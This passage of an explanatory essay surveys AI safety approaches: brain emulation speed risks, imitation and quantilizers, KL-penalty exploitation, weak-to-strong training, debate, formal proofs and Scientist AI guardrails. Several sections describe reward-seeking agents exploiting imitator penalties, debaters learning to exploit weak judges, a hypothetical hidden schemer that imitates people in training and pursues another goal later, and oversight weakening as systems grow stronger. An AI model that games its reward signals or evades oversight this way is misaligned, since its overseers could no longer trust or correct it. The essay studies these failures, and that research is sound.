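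We also run out of evidence quickly. If the original behaved well for 40 years as an adult, the copy will live through another 40 years in about 15 days. After that, we can't use the original's life to judge how such a mind behaves. The copy may have spent most of those 40 years alone, since a person who took a minute to answer a question would keep it waiting for what felt like most of a day.

Even without loneliness or boredom, small risks add up. Imagine that a person has a one in 1,000 chance each year of seriously abusing their position. Over one calendar year, the copy lives for 1,000 years, and its chance of doing so at least once is

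1 − (0.999)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the result is still about 10%. The calculation assumes that the risk is constant and each year is independent of the last. Someone who has behaved well for centuries may be safer than this suggests, while someone whose character slowly drifts may be more dangerous. But anyone who claims that the copy is as safe as its original has to specify whether they mean per year of the copy's life or per year of ours.

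The copy's operators could avoid most of these problems by running it at normal speed. They could also restore it from a backup after every eight hours of its experience, which would be every 29 seconds at full speed. It would then never grow old or spend years planning, but it also couldn't remember a long project. Equally fast copies could watch one another, though copies of one person might share the same weaknesses. Each of these measures either makes the copy less useful or relies on minds like the one being supervised. If the copy can suffer, erasing its memory every 29 seconds may also be wrong.

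A human brain running this fast is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of a human-scale cerebellum, with 68 billion very simplified neurons, that ran 578 times slower than real time on an older supercomputer. Speeds would probably rise in stages, so operators could learn from slower copies before trying faster ones.

### What might arrive before a faithful copy

The safety case for emulation also assumes that researchers will complete the copy before someone uses what they learned along the way. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this may not happen, because work on scanning and modelling brains could reveal how the cortex learns long before it produces a working copy of a person. AI developers could then use the same learning principles in a machine they designed themselves. Bostrom feared that this brain-inspired AI would be especially unsafe,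 because it might have much of the brain's ability without human values.

AI has borrowed from the brain in this way before. Studies of the visual cortex helped inspire convolutional networks, which became some of the most successful programs for recognising images. Their designers didn't need to copy the whole visual system.

Bostrom also pointed out that a successful emulation might only postpone the problem. Emulated scientists working at high speed could soon invent an artificial superintelligence, so people would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then of the superintelligence. The emulations might help with the second danger if they were trustworthy and did not rush.

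Other kinds of AI have advanced much faster than brain emulation. Language models already do a growing share of AI research. The best brain models can predict when a fly will extend its mouthparts. A human emulation is therefore unlikely to be the first machine with general intelligence, though AI might later help to build one. For now, neuroscience is more likely to affect safety through partial knowledge of the brain than through a complete emulation, so the order of discoveries matters. Byrnes would like researchers to understand the drives behind human kindness before they fully understand how the cortex learns.

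## Can imitation keep an AI at human level?

Developers could make an AI act as a person would without copying anyone's brain. They could train it to imitate people, or let it choose only among things that people do. A perfect imitation of one person, working alone at that person's speed, would seem to be no more capable or dangerous than that person. Imitation could therefore be a way to stop at human level on purpose, but the actual proposals all depart from these conditions.

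### Cognitive Emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI alignment company Conjecture, proposed building AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wanted to emulate human reasoning using either neural networks or ordinary code, which in Marr's terms means copying it at the algorithmic level.

Conjecture wanted to make a system's abilities predictable. Developers of large networks often learn what a model can do only after training it, and users were still finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Conjecture called computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and wanted to use as little of it as possible. Builders who understood a system's parts could keep its abilities within the human range, where existing laws and institutions work tolerably well. Conjecture's test was whether an organisation could replace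 its staff with these systems without behaving very differently.

Conjecture also expected to leave out most human emotions and desires. This raises the same problem as copying only part of the brain, because nobody has experience with a mind that has human reasoning but no human feelings.

The proposal's main weakness was its lack of detail. Conjecture withheld most of the technical plan because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it would work. ACT-R and Soar gave reason for doubt, since they also had parts that people understood and neither grew into a general intelligence. Conjecture admitted that much of human intuition is itself "Magic". A strong chess player often sees a good move without being able to explain how, so a program made only of explainable steps would lack part of what makes people good at chess.

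The other difficulty was competition, since Conjecture accepted that its route to AGI was slower. It compared the route to Deep Blue, which took a lot of specialised human work and was still much weaker than the simpler AlphaZero. In the online discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader complained that the plan had little connection with other safety research and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another saw the plan's difference from other research as a merit. Conjecture also didn't claim that the plan would prevent misuse, and assumed that the user would be careful.

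The idea later became less ambitious. Conjecture's web page *Cognitive Emulation* describes software that automates business workflows, built from components that use language models sparingly and for specific tasks. Conjecture's *Redefining AI Safety* still presents this as a new architecture for controllable AI. The approach may produce reliable office software, but success there would be weak evidence that anyone can keep a general system at human level.

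### Building in human limits

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed starting instead with a capable machine and holding it back. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability at that task. They surveyed human intellectual limits and suggested restricting an AI's memory and computing power accordingly. The player in Turing's game who takes thirty seconds to get a sum wrong is an early example of the idea.

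Choosing the right limits is hard. People can hold only about seven digits in mind, but a person with a notebook can keep thousands. A model's abilities are also uneven, so a restriction that brought its mathematics down to human level might leave it unable to make sense of a picture.

Such limits are also easy to remove. The owner of a restricted machine can restore its memory whenever a competitor gets ahead, and a machine with internet access might find more computing power for itself.

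### Choosing among human-like actions

A quantilizer is a more precise compromise between imitating people and surpassing them. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the problem is that an agent that maximises a score will exploit anything the score leaves out. An agent told to make money on the stock market, for example, might do so in a way that crashes the market. A quantilizer chooses differently:

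1. It starts with a range of possible actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one.
2. It ranks them by expected score.
3. It picks at random from the best fraction q, using the same weights.

If a person would take an action with probability p, the quantilizer takes it with probability p/q if it is in the best fraction, and never otherwise. Every action therefore becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was for the person. The same is true of all harmful actions taken together:

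P(harm) ≤ p(harm) / q

If a person has a one in a million chance of doing something harmful and q is 1%, the quantilizer's chance of doing it is at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

For example, suppose people are equally likely to choose any of a million plans, one of which is harmful. The quantilizer keeps the 10,000 plans with the highest scores and picks one at random. The harmful plan has a one in 10,000 chance of being picked if it is among them, and no chance otherwise. An agent that maximised the score would always choose the harmful plan if it scored highest.

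| Fraction q | Greatest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 100% (plain imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | Certain |

Taylor proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The gain in ability is limited too. At 1%, each action is about as good as a person's best in a hundred, which is still something a person might do.

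The guarantee is much weaker when the quantilizer acts repeatedly. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and a person has a one in 100 chance of taking each, independently of the others. The person then has a one in a million chance of taking all three. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately, with q at 1%, can make each step 100 times as likely, so the disaster could become certain. If it ranked whole three-step plans instead, the chance of disaster would be at most one in 10,000, but ranking whole plans becomes impractical as they get longer.

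The guarantee also fails when ordinary human actions are risky. If a person in a crisis has a one in 50 chance of causing a disaster, a limit of 100 times that chance gives no protection, because it is above 100%.

Developers already use something similar, called best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If one answer in a million is harmful, the chance that 100 answers include a harmful one is about one in 10,000, the same as the quantilizer's limit. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this method is vulnerable when the scores are accurate only for typical answers. The chosen answer may then be an unusual one that the scoring model overrated.

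### When a learned model stands in for the person

All of these calculations require knowing how likely a person is to take each action. In practice, developers have only a network that has learned to predict people. Suppose a person would never do a certain harmful thing, but in an unfamiliar situation the network gives it a chance of one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q at 1% might then do it one time in ten.

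Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, found that a similar constraint on language models has the same weakness. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving away from its base model, the version that only predicts text. They measure the distance by the KL divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a))

Here π(a) is the trained model's probability for an action and β(a) is the base model's. If the trained model always does something the base model would do 1% of the time, the penalty is log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty rises to about 13.8 for something the base model would do once in a million times, and it is infinite for something the base model would never do, so it looks like strong protection.

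But the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, and the imitator may not be close to the person. Two explanations can fit someone's past behaviour perfectly, just as "always red" and "red three times, then blue" both fitted the flashing light. The first is that she always acts as she has so far. The second is that she acts that way until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the second takes ten more bits to describe, an imitator that favours simple explanations will give it about a thousandth of the weight of the first.

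That is enough for a reward-seeking agent to exploit. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to the second pattern for a one-off penalty of about 7. Continuing adds almost no penalty, because once the new behaviour has appeared, the imitator predicts more of it. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent can get close to the highest possible reward with a penalty that depends mainly on how simple its goal and the new event are. This holds even though the person would never have acted this way.

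More training data hardly helps, because it reduces the number of simple events that have never happened extremely slowly. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because new road conditions keep turning up no matter how much driving they record.

To test part of this, Cohen and colleagues set up conversations between a teacher and a student, both based on the language model Mixtral. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive, and capped its total KL divergence for each conversation at 10 or 20. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. Empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned half the maximum score. Most of the divergence came in the first few exchanges, and staying silent after that added almost none.

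A cost of 10 corresponds to behaviour with odds of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The silent teacher was therefore close to the imitator but probably much further from real people. In comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained teacher over the one with a budget of 20 about 89% of the time.

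A silent teacher is unhelpful rather than dangerous. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible program, and the researchers say today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. But the experiment confirms that an agent can stay within a fairly tight limit and still behave in ways people rarely would.

### An imitator that asks for help

One remedy is to make the imitator more cautious. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that, when unsure, asks for help from the person it is imitating. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the person's behaviour that is still plausible. It asks for help with the remaining probability.

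Suppose one plausible explanation gives a driver a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, while another gives 50% for each. The imitator turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks the driver the other 20%. If any plausible explanation rules an action out, the imitator never takes it.

The imitator is never more likely than the person to take any given action, as long as the true explanation of the person's behavior is among those it considers. Limiting how far an AI can depart from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as applying the same limit to its distance from the person. The imitator's questions also become rare as it learns.

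The exact method needs far too much computation, and nobody knows a good way to approximate it for a large model. Someone must also be available to answer its questions. Cohen and colleagues expect that an agent kept close to such an imitator could still be "decently-superhuman", so even this cautious design is a way to avoid catastrophe rather than to keep an AI at human level.

### How imitators outdo the people they copy

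Imitators can surpass the people they imitate even without reinforcement learning. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of online chess games, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models were never given the rules and were trained only to predict the next character in the record. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model with the 1000 limit was over 400 points above the best players it had learned from, enough for an expected score of more than 90% against them.

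The models surpassed their players because they in effect took a majority vote. Suppose five players face the same position. Three find the best move and the other two make different blunders. A model that imitates the group exactly will play the best move 60% of the time, the same as the group's average. If its operators set it to always play the most probable move, it will play the best one every time. This setting is called low temperature, and the models surpassed their players only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from a few positions, as we would expect if the models were avoiding occasional blunders.

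Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because their moves were less varied. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions no expert could. The experiment therefore shows that a model can modestly outperform the players it imitates, up to the level of a decent amateur.

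Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who would rather build a "Scientist AI" that doesn't act on goals, describe larger advantages in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). An imitator can learn from specialists in every field, and might connect a result in chemistry with one in medicine when no one person knows both. It can also use tools, search through many options quickly and run as many copies of itself at the same time. None of this requires a step of reasoning that a person couldn't take.

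Users could also ask a model to predict what people who don't exist would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes imitating the people in the training data from predicting what other people would write. There is no reason to expect a model that purely imitates people to be more able than they are. But a model might predict the notes of an imaginary scientist who was better than any in its data. Hubinger and colleagues think its ability would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do, which is much more than any actual person can do.

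### Is imitation still safer?

An imitator can be more capable than a person and still be less dangerous than other AIs of similar ability. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and a sufficiently advanced imitator should not make such an obvious mistake.

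They then answer six arguments for expecting disaster anyway. Three of them concern what might happen inside the imitator:

- **It contains a planner.** To imitate an engineer, an AI must be able to work out plans, and Yudkowsky argued that this ability could become dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. The planner is there to predict what the engineer would do, and nothing connects it to a scheme of its own.
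- **It continues a frightening story.** An AI might come to predict its own words as those of a superintelligence in a story about conquering the world. But it would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to conquer the world either.
- **It contains a schemer.** A hidden agent might imitate people during training and pursue another goal later. Throughout training, its only useful job would be to let the rest of the network imitate people. A fixed setting could do that equally well, so training should tend to replace the agent or put its part of the network to better use.

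The reply about scheming is the least certain. Cohen and Hutter admit that it isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. Their overall case also concerns extinction, so it gives less reassurance about lesser harms. Many people commit fraud, for example, and a good imitator of people in general would sometimes commit it too.

Cohen and Hutter also helped to write the 2024 paper on the limits of staying close to an imitator. The two positions are compatible because an imitator running by itself will seldom do the strange things it can't rule out, while an agent trained to maximise reward has an incentive to find them. They therefore want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and leave imitation learners much freer. This distinction seems reasonable, but today's leading assistants fall on both sides of it because their training combines imitation with reinforcement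 learning.

### The price of stopping at imitation

Developers add reinforcement learning because imitation alone limits what their systems can do. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) accepted that an agent that imitates well-behaved people closely enough should behave well too. But they expected imitation to fall behind for several reasons. It needs demonstrations by experts, whereas people who can't do a task can often judge the result. Some of the most important thinking also leaves little trace in what people do. A scientist might solve a problem by noticing that it resembles one in another field, and the published solution may not mention this.

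Leike and colleagues thought that imitators would surpass people mainly by working faster and more reliably and by smoothing out human inconsistencies, much as the chess models later did. They concluded that imitation was "unlikely to be competitive with other strategies" in the longer term. They still saw it as a useful stepping stone, because imitators could serve as research assistants that help make more capable systems safe.

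Competition is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep AI at human level. If a company stops at imitation, its rivals have a reason to go further and win over its customers. Imitation is the safer method, but it will last only if it is good enough for most purposes or if governments require every company to use it.

### One act, one system or many copies

Even if everyone did stop at imitation, a limit on each action would not limit what a group can achieve. Leike and colleagues describe a system that answers hard questions by imitating how an expert breaks them down. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, it would split the question into how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. Copies of the system could answer each part, splitting it further if necessary. An ordinary person might be able to take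 every step, but thousands of copies working together could answer questions that would take one person more than a lifetime.

The same arithmetic applies to harm. Suppose a company runs 10,000 perfect imitations of a careful person, each making 1,000 decisions a day, and one decision in a million is harmful. At the same pace, the person would make one harmful decision about every three years, while the copies together would make ten a day. If the copies were quantilizers with q at 1%, they might make up to 1,000 a day. To average one a year, the risk per decision would have to be below one in 3.6 billion, and nobody could establish a risk that low by watching people.

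Identical copies of an AI might all fall for the same trick at once, so their errors may not be spread evenly. They would also share any goals they had, which Bengio and colleagues think makes it easier for copies to work together against human interests.

A quantilizer can limit the risk of a single act if its model of what people do is accurate enough. Limiting the ability of a single system is harder, because the system can combine many people's knowledge and repeat its best work. Imitation does not limit what a large group of copies can do, so the operators would have to restrict how many copies run, how fast they work and what they may do without a person's approval.

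## What does aiming past human ability demand for safety?

Several leading developers say they want to go beyond human level and build superintelligence. If a machine is better than the best people at its work, nobody is skilled enough to check that work in the ordinary way. A good imitation of a person does not raise this problem.

### What developers say they are aiming at

In its charter, OpenAI says it wants AGI to be "highly autonomous" and better than people at most valuable work, and it sets no upper limit on ability. It also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with another careful project with good values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. This would typically happen once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

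OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left this promise out of the newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He expects there will be periods when OpenAI has to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) name an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. They also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, but don't say what would make it necessary.

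Mark Zuckerberg wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence. In Meta's August 2026 letter *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody, because people's values conflict. He would rely instead on a balance of power. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Meta promises that its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and that most of its computing power will serve people's own goals, limiting AI that improves itself to a smaller share.

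The promise about computing power is weaker than it sounds, because a self-improving AI might, as Zuckerberg mentions, get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. With that advantage, an AI running on 1% of the world's computers would match the other 99%. The balance would hold only if everyone else got the improved methods quickly and defence kept up with attack. Good lawyers can answer a bad one in court, but a million well-meaning biologists may not be able to stop one person from releasing a virus. Zuckerberg's answer is to control dangerous materials and develop cures faster.

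Safe Superintelligence, a company led by Ilya Sutskever, plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence. It wants its systems to become more capable "as fast as possible" but never faster than its work on safety. It gives no specific limits and doesn't explain how it will compare progress on capability with progress on safety. According to FutureSearch, Sutskever acknowledged in November 2025 that even a plan to go straight to superintelligence would probably involve a gradual release.

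Microsoft promises the clearest limits. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, describes systems that mostly specialise in one domain, have restricted autonomy and stay under human control (Suleyman, 2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*). He accepts that these limits will make the systems somewhat less capable (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). He has also promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*).

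A medical system that only diagnoses patients fits these limits, but Suleyman also wants an AI companion for everyone that helps with learning, work and daily life, which is hardly a single domain. He acknowledges a larger problem, which is that nobody he has met has a "reassuring answer" to how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are.

### When people can't judge the answer

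Developers already train assistants with human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant can become better than its raters, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, but the method fails when they can't recognise one.

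Suppose an AI designs 100 power grids. Half are sound, and half are cheaper because of a flaw that no rater can see. The raters will prefer the cheaper designs, and training will make such designs more common, even if the AI intends no harm. Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal, so we can't expect a more capable AI to correct the raters' mistake out of good will.

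Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that wrongly approving an answer does more damage than wrongly rejecting one. Rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, but approving a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well people judge an expert who may be wrong. They used questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether researchers have safety concerns about mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played a lone expert and argued for one of two statements, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. People chose the true statement 51% of the time before the exchange and 49% afterwards, so the expert did not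 help them. The test is harsher than ordinary use, where nobody instructs an assistant to defend falsehoods half the time. But it shows that non-experts can't reliably separate good arguments from bad ones when they hear only one side.

Zuckerberg's plan has the same problem. He argues that people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, developers will have solved alignment. But widespread use would be better evidence that people trust the agents than that the agents are aligned. Users can notice when an agent books the wrong flight, but they may never find out that its pension advice was poor.

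### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to study this problem before superhuman systems existed. They let a small model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, which made it a passable but unreliable teacher.
2. The teacher labelled new questions, with many mistakes.
3. A much larger model, the student, trained on those labels.
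4. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

recovered share = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

Say the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on perfect labels 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the score with perfect labels, or 75% of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of it.

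Students often did better than their teachers. A large model has already learned a great deal from its earlier training, so the labels mainly serve to identify the task. A bright pupil can likewise learn arithmetic from an answer key with misprints, because the misprints follow no pattern. But if the author of the key misunderstood fractions, the pupil may learn the misunderstanding too. Human supervisors probably make many such systematic mistakes.

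*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that neither Burns and colleagues' students nor those in several later studies recovered the whole gap. Its method comes much closer by discarding doubtful labels. A small network uses the teacher's internal activity to predict whether each label is right, and the student trains on the labels that pass. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, these students matched and sometimes beat students trained on correct answers. A student can then teach a stronger one, and the gains build up along the chain.

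It is unclear how well this would work with human teachers. Researchers can read all of a small model's internal activity, but not all of a person's. The network that predicts mistakes also has to learn from questions with known answers, so it will help with harder questions only if a teacher's mistakes on them show the same signs.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines how reward models perform on kinds of preferences that their training didn't include. It separates the accuracy lost because the preferences are unfamiliar from the accuracy lost because a weak teacher labeled the training data. For example, a reward model might score 80% on a new kind of preference after training on correct labels for that kind, 72% after training on correct labels for a different kind, and 71% after training on a weak teacher's labels for that different kind. Unfamiliarity would then account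 for eight percentage points of the loss and the weak teacher for one.

In the real tests, the weak teacher lowered the best method's score by 0.23 points, compared with between 1.05 and 2.83 for three others. Much of the best method's remaining shortfall came from unfamiliarity, and correct labels would not have removed it. This matters because developers would have to train a superhuman system on tasks that people can judge and then use it on tasks that they can't, so the system would face unfamiliar tasks even if its teacher were perfect.

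Researchers can also measure how well all these methods work only because they kept the right answers to check against. If a system surpassed everyone, nobody could supply the value for "best possible" in the formula.

### Letting AIs argue

Another approach is to help the judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, a person or a weaker AI decides which is right, and developers reward the winner. They hope lying will be a losing strategy, because each AI has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

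Suppose, for example, that one AI gives the result of a 1,024-step calculation, the other says it is wrong, and the judge can check only one step. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they agree, the mistake must be in the second half, and if they disagree, there is one in the first. Ten rounds of halving leave a single disputed step, which the judge can check. An honest debater can therefore beat a liar even if the judge could never have done the whole calculation.

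Debate depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake in an argument is. Some arguments are so complicated that neither side can find the flaw, and "there must be an error somewhere" won't persuade a judge. Theorists have designed newer forms of debate to reduce this problem.

Carro and colleagues' results with people are encouraging but modest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words a turn. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions that the debate hadn't covered. Carro and colleagues say this shows that the benefit carried over, but by their own statistical test, the rise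 could easily have been chance.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might have been due to chance. Discussion among judges could also do harm. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened in more varied panels.

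Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version, one copy of a strong model answers a question, another copy criticises or endorses the answer, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. They compared this with a setup in which the judge saw only the first copy's defence of its answer. The score in the table gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones.

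| Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

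Critics helped in the three pairs where they were clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their objections. For example, a critic might give an input that would make a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the judges checked much less once a critic was present and treated its objection as one more opinion. Adding rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with fewer steps. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

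A superhuman critic would easily be better than a human judge. It is less certain that the judge could check the critic's objections, which may be as hard to assess as the answer itself. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best for a given difference in ability between the two sides, but in every game oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

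Most of these experiments use debate to judge finished models, but its inventors wanted to use it to train models. Carro and colleagues cite two early results on such training from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with debate were less likely to earn rewards in unintended ways than models given ordinary training with AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

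Questions of value are harder still. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested subjective questions, where neither the judge nor the debaters could appeal to a right answer. Models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. This could help the correct answer win on a factual question, if the model believes it, but on a question about how to treat criminals it would favor whatever opinions the model picked up in training.

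### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics largely escapes the problem. A proof in Lean, the program that checked OpenAI's matrix multiplication result, is a list of small steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly simple program checks the steps one at a time, and neither persuasive wording nor length makes it less reliable. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, or even be able to follow the proof. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, which human referees might need years to read.

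People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. To avoid special cases, Lean's main mathematics library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. The statement "1/x is never 0" is therefore false in that library, though it is true in ordinary mathematics, where 1/0 is undefined. A wrong definition could similarly make an impressive-looking theorem trivial. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can check it.

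Software offers some of the same protection. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, and a computer can check a proof that a program never opens another user's files. But someone must first think to forbid this, and a proof about the program can't prevent an employee from giving away a password.

Most important questions can't be stated as theorems. Axioms can't settle whether a new drug is safe in pregnancy, so doctors have to test it and wait. It might take 40 years to learn whether a pension plan was sound, and by then it will be too late to change it. We may never agree on whether a law is fair. Elasky and colleagues note that AI already lags in work that computers can't easily score, such as creative writing and designing experiments. Nobody knows how to state "Is this AI honest?" as a theorem either.

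### Understanding without acting

Yoshua Bengio would avoid part of the problem by not building superhuman agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues argue that AI developers have copied both human intelligence and the human drive to change the world, but need only the intelligence. Their Scientist AI would have a world model that produces theories to explain what it observes, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

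A language model that imitates text will learn to repeat a false rumour that thousands of web pages repeat. A Scientist AI should instead treat each page as evidence that somebody wrote it, then consider why. The writer may have believed the rumour, profited from it or been joking. The system would then explain human motives but have no reason to adopt them.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system for scientific research, for work on safer AI and as a guardrail. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk was too high. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, which should bring it closer to the one best solution to its training objective.

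Keeping understanding separate from agency is difficult, partly because predictions can affect what happens. If a respected AI forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accuracy in the real world could therefore learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would keep the system's training separate from its effects on the world and have it predict what would happen if it didn't exist. This removes the incentive, but the forecast then assumes that depositors never see it. A regulator who wants to know what will happen after the forecast is published has to ask a different, riskier question.

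Users can also build an agent around a system that only answers questions. A short program could list possible plans, ask the system how likely each is to make the program's owner rich, carry out the best one and start again. The combination would pursue a goal with superhuman foresight, even though no part of the Scientist AI would have one. Bengio and colleagues themselves explain how to turn the system's predictions into designs for experiments. A guardrail could block dangerous requests, but only while the owner leaves it on.

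The risk that the system will have goals of its own seems smaller. To find a good theory, it has to choose which ideas to pursue, but a directed search doesn't require goals about the outside world. A chess engine searches hard without trying to affect anything beyond the board. However, the argument from a single best solution describes an ideal that a real network can only approximate, and nobody has shown how close a large network would come.

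The guardrail also brings back the question of how people would check superhuman work. For common harms, they can compare forecasts with results. If the system gives each of many actions a 1% chance of causing harm, about one in 100 should cause it. Disasters that have never happened provide no results to compare, and the guardrail matters most for those.

A Scientist AI could be much safer than an agent of similar ability, as long as both its design and the law limit what people can connect it to.

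### Banning or pacing superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Albergotti reports that hundreds of prominent people backed it, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. If Suleyman is right that nobody has a reassuring answer about containment, the scientific condition is far from met. It would also be hard to decide what to prohibit, because a regulator would have to judge a model's abilities before it was trained, using some sign such as the amount of computing power.

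Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep The Future Human* (2025) against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Machines with two of the three can be powerful and remain tools. For example, AlphaFold is extremely capable but only predicts the shapes of proteins, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A system with all three could do nearly any job without supervision and would be much harder to control. Aguirre would enforce this limit by tracking computing power, making developers strictly liable for harm and setting stricter safety standards for riskier systems.

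According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Aguirre responded to Zuckerberg's letter by saying that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asking governments to help bring about a pause. Aguirre's proposal would leave people most of what they want from AI, including new medicines, and it resembles Microsoft's promised limits on domain and autonomy. But the short program that turns a Scientist AI into an agent would work on any capable general tool. If a company lets anyone download a model, as Zuckerberg says Meta will do again, nobody can prevent users from adding autonomy.

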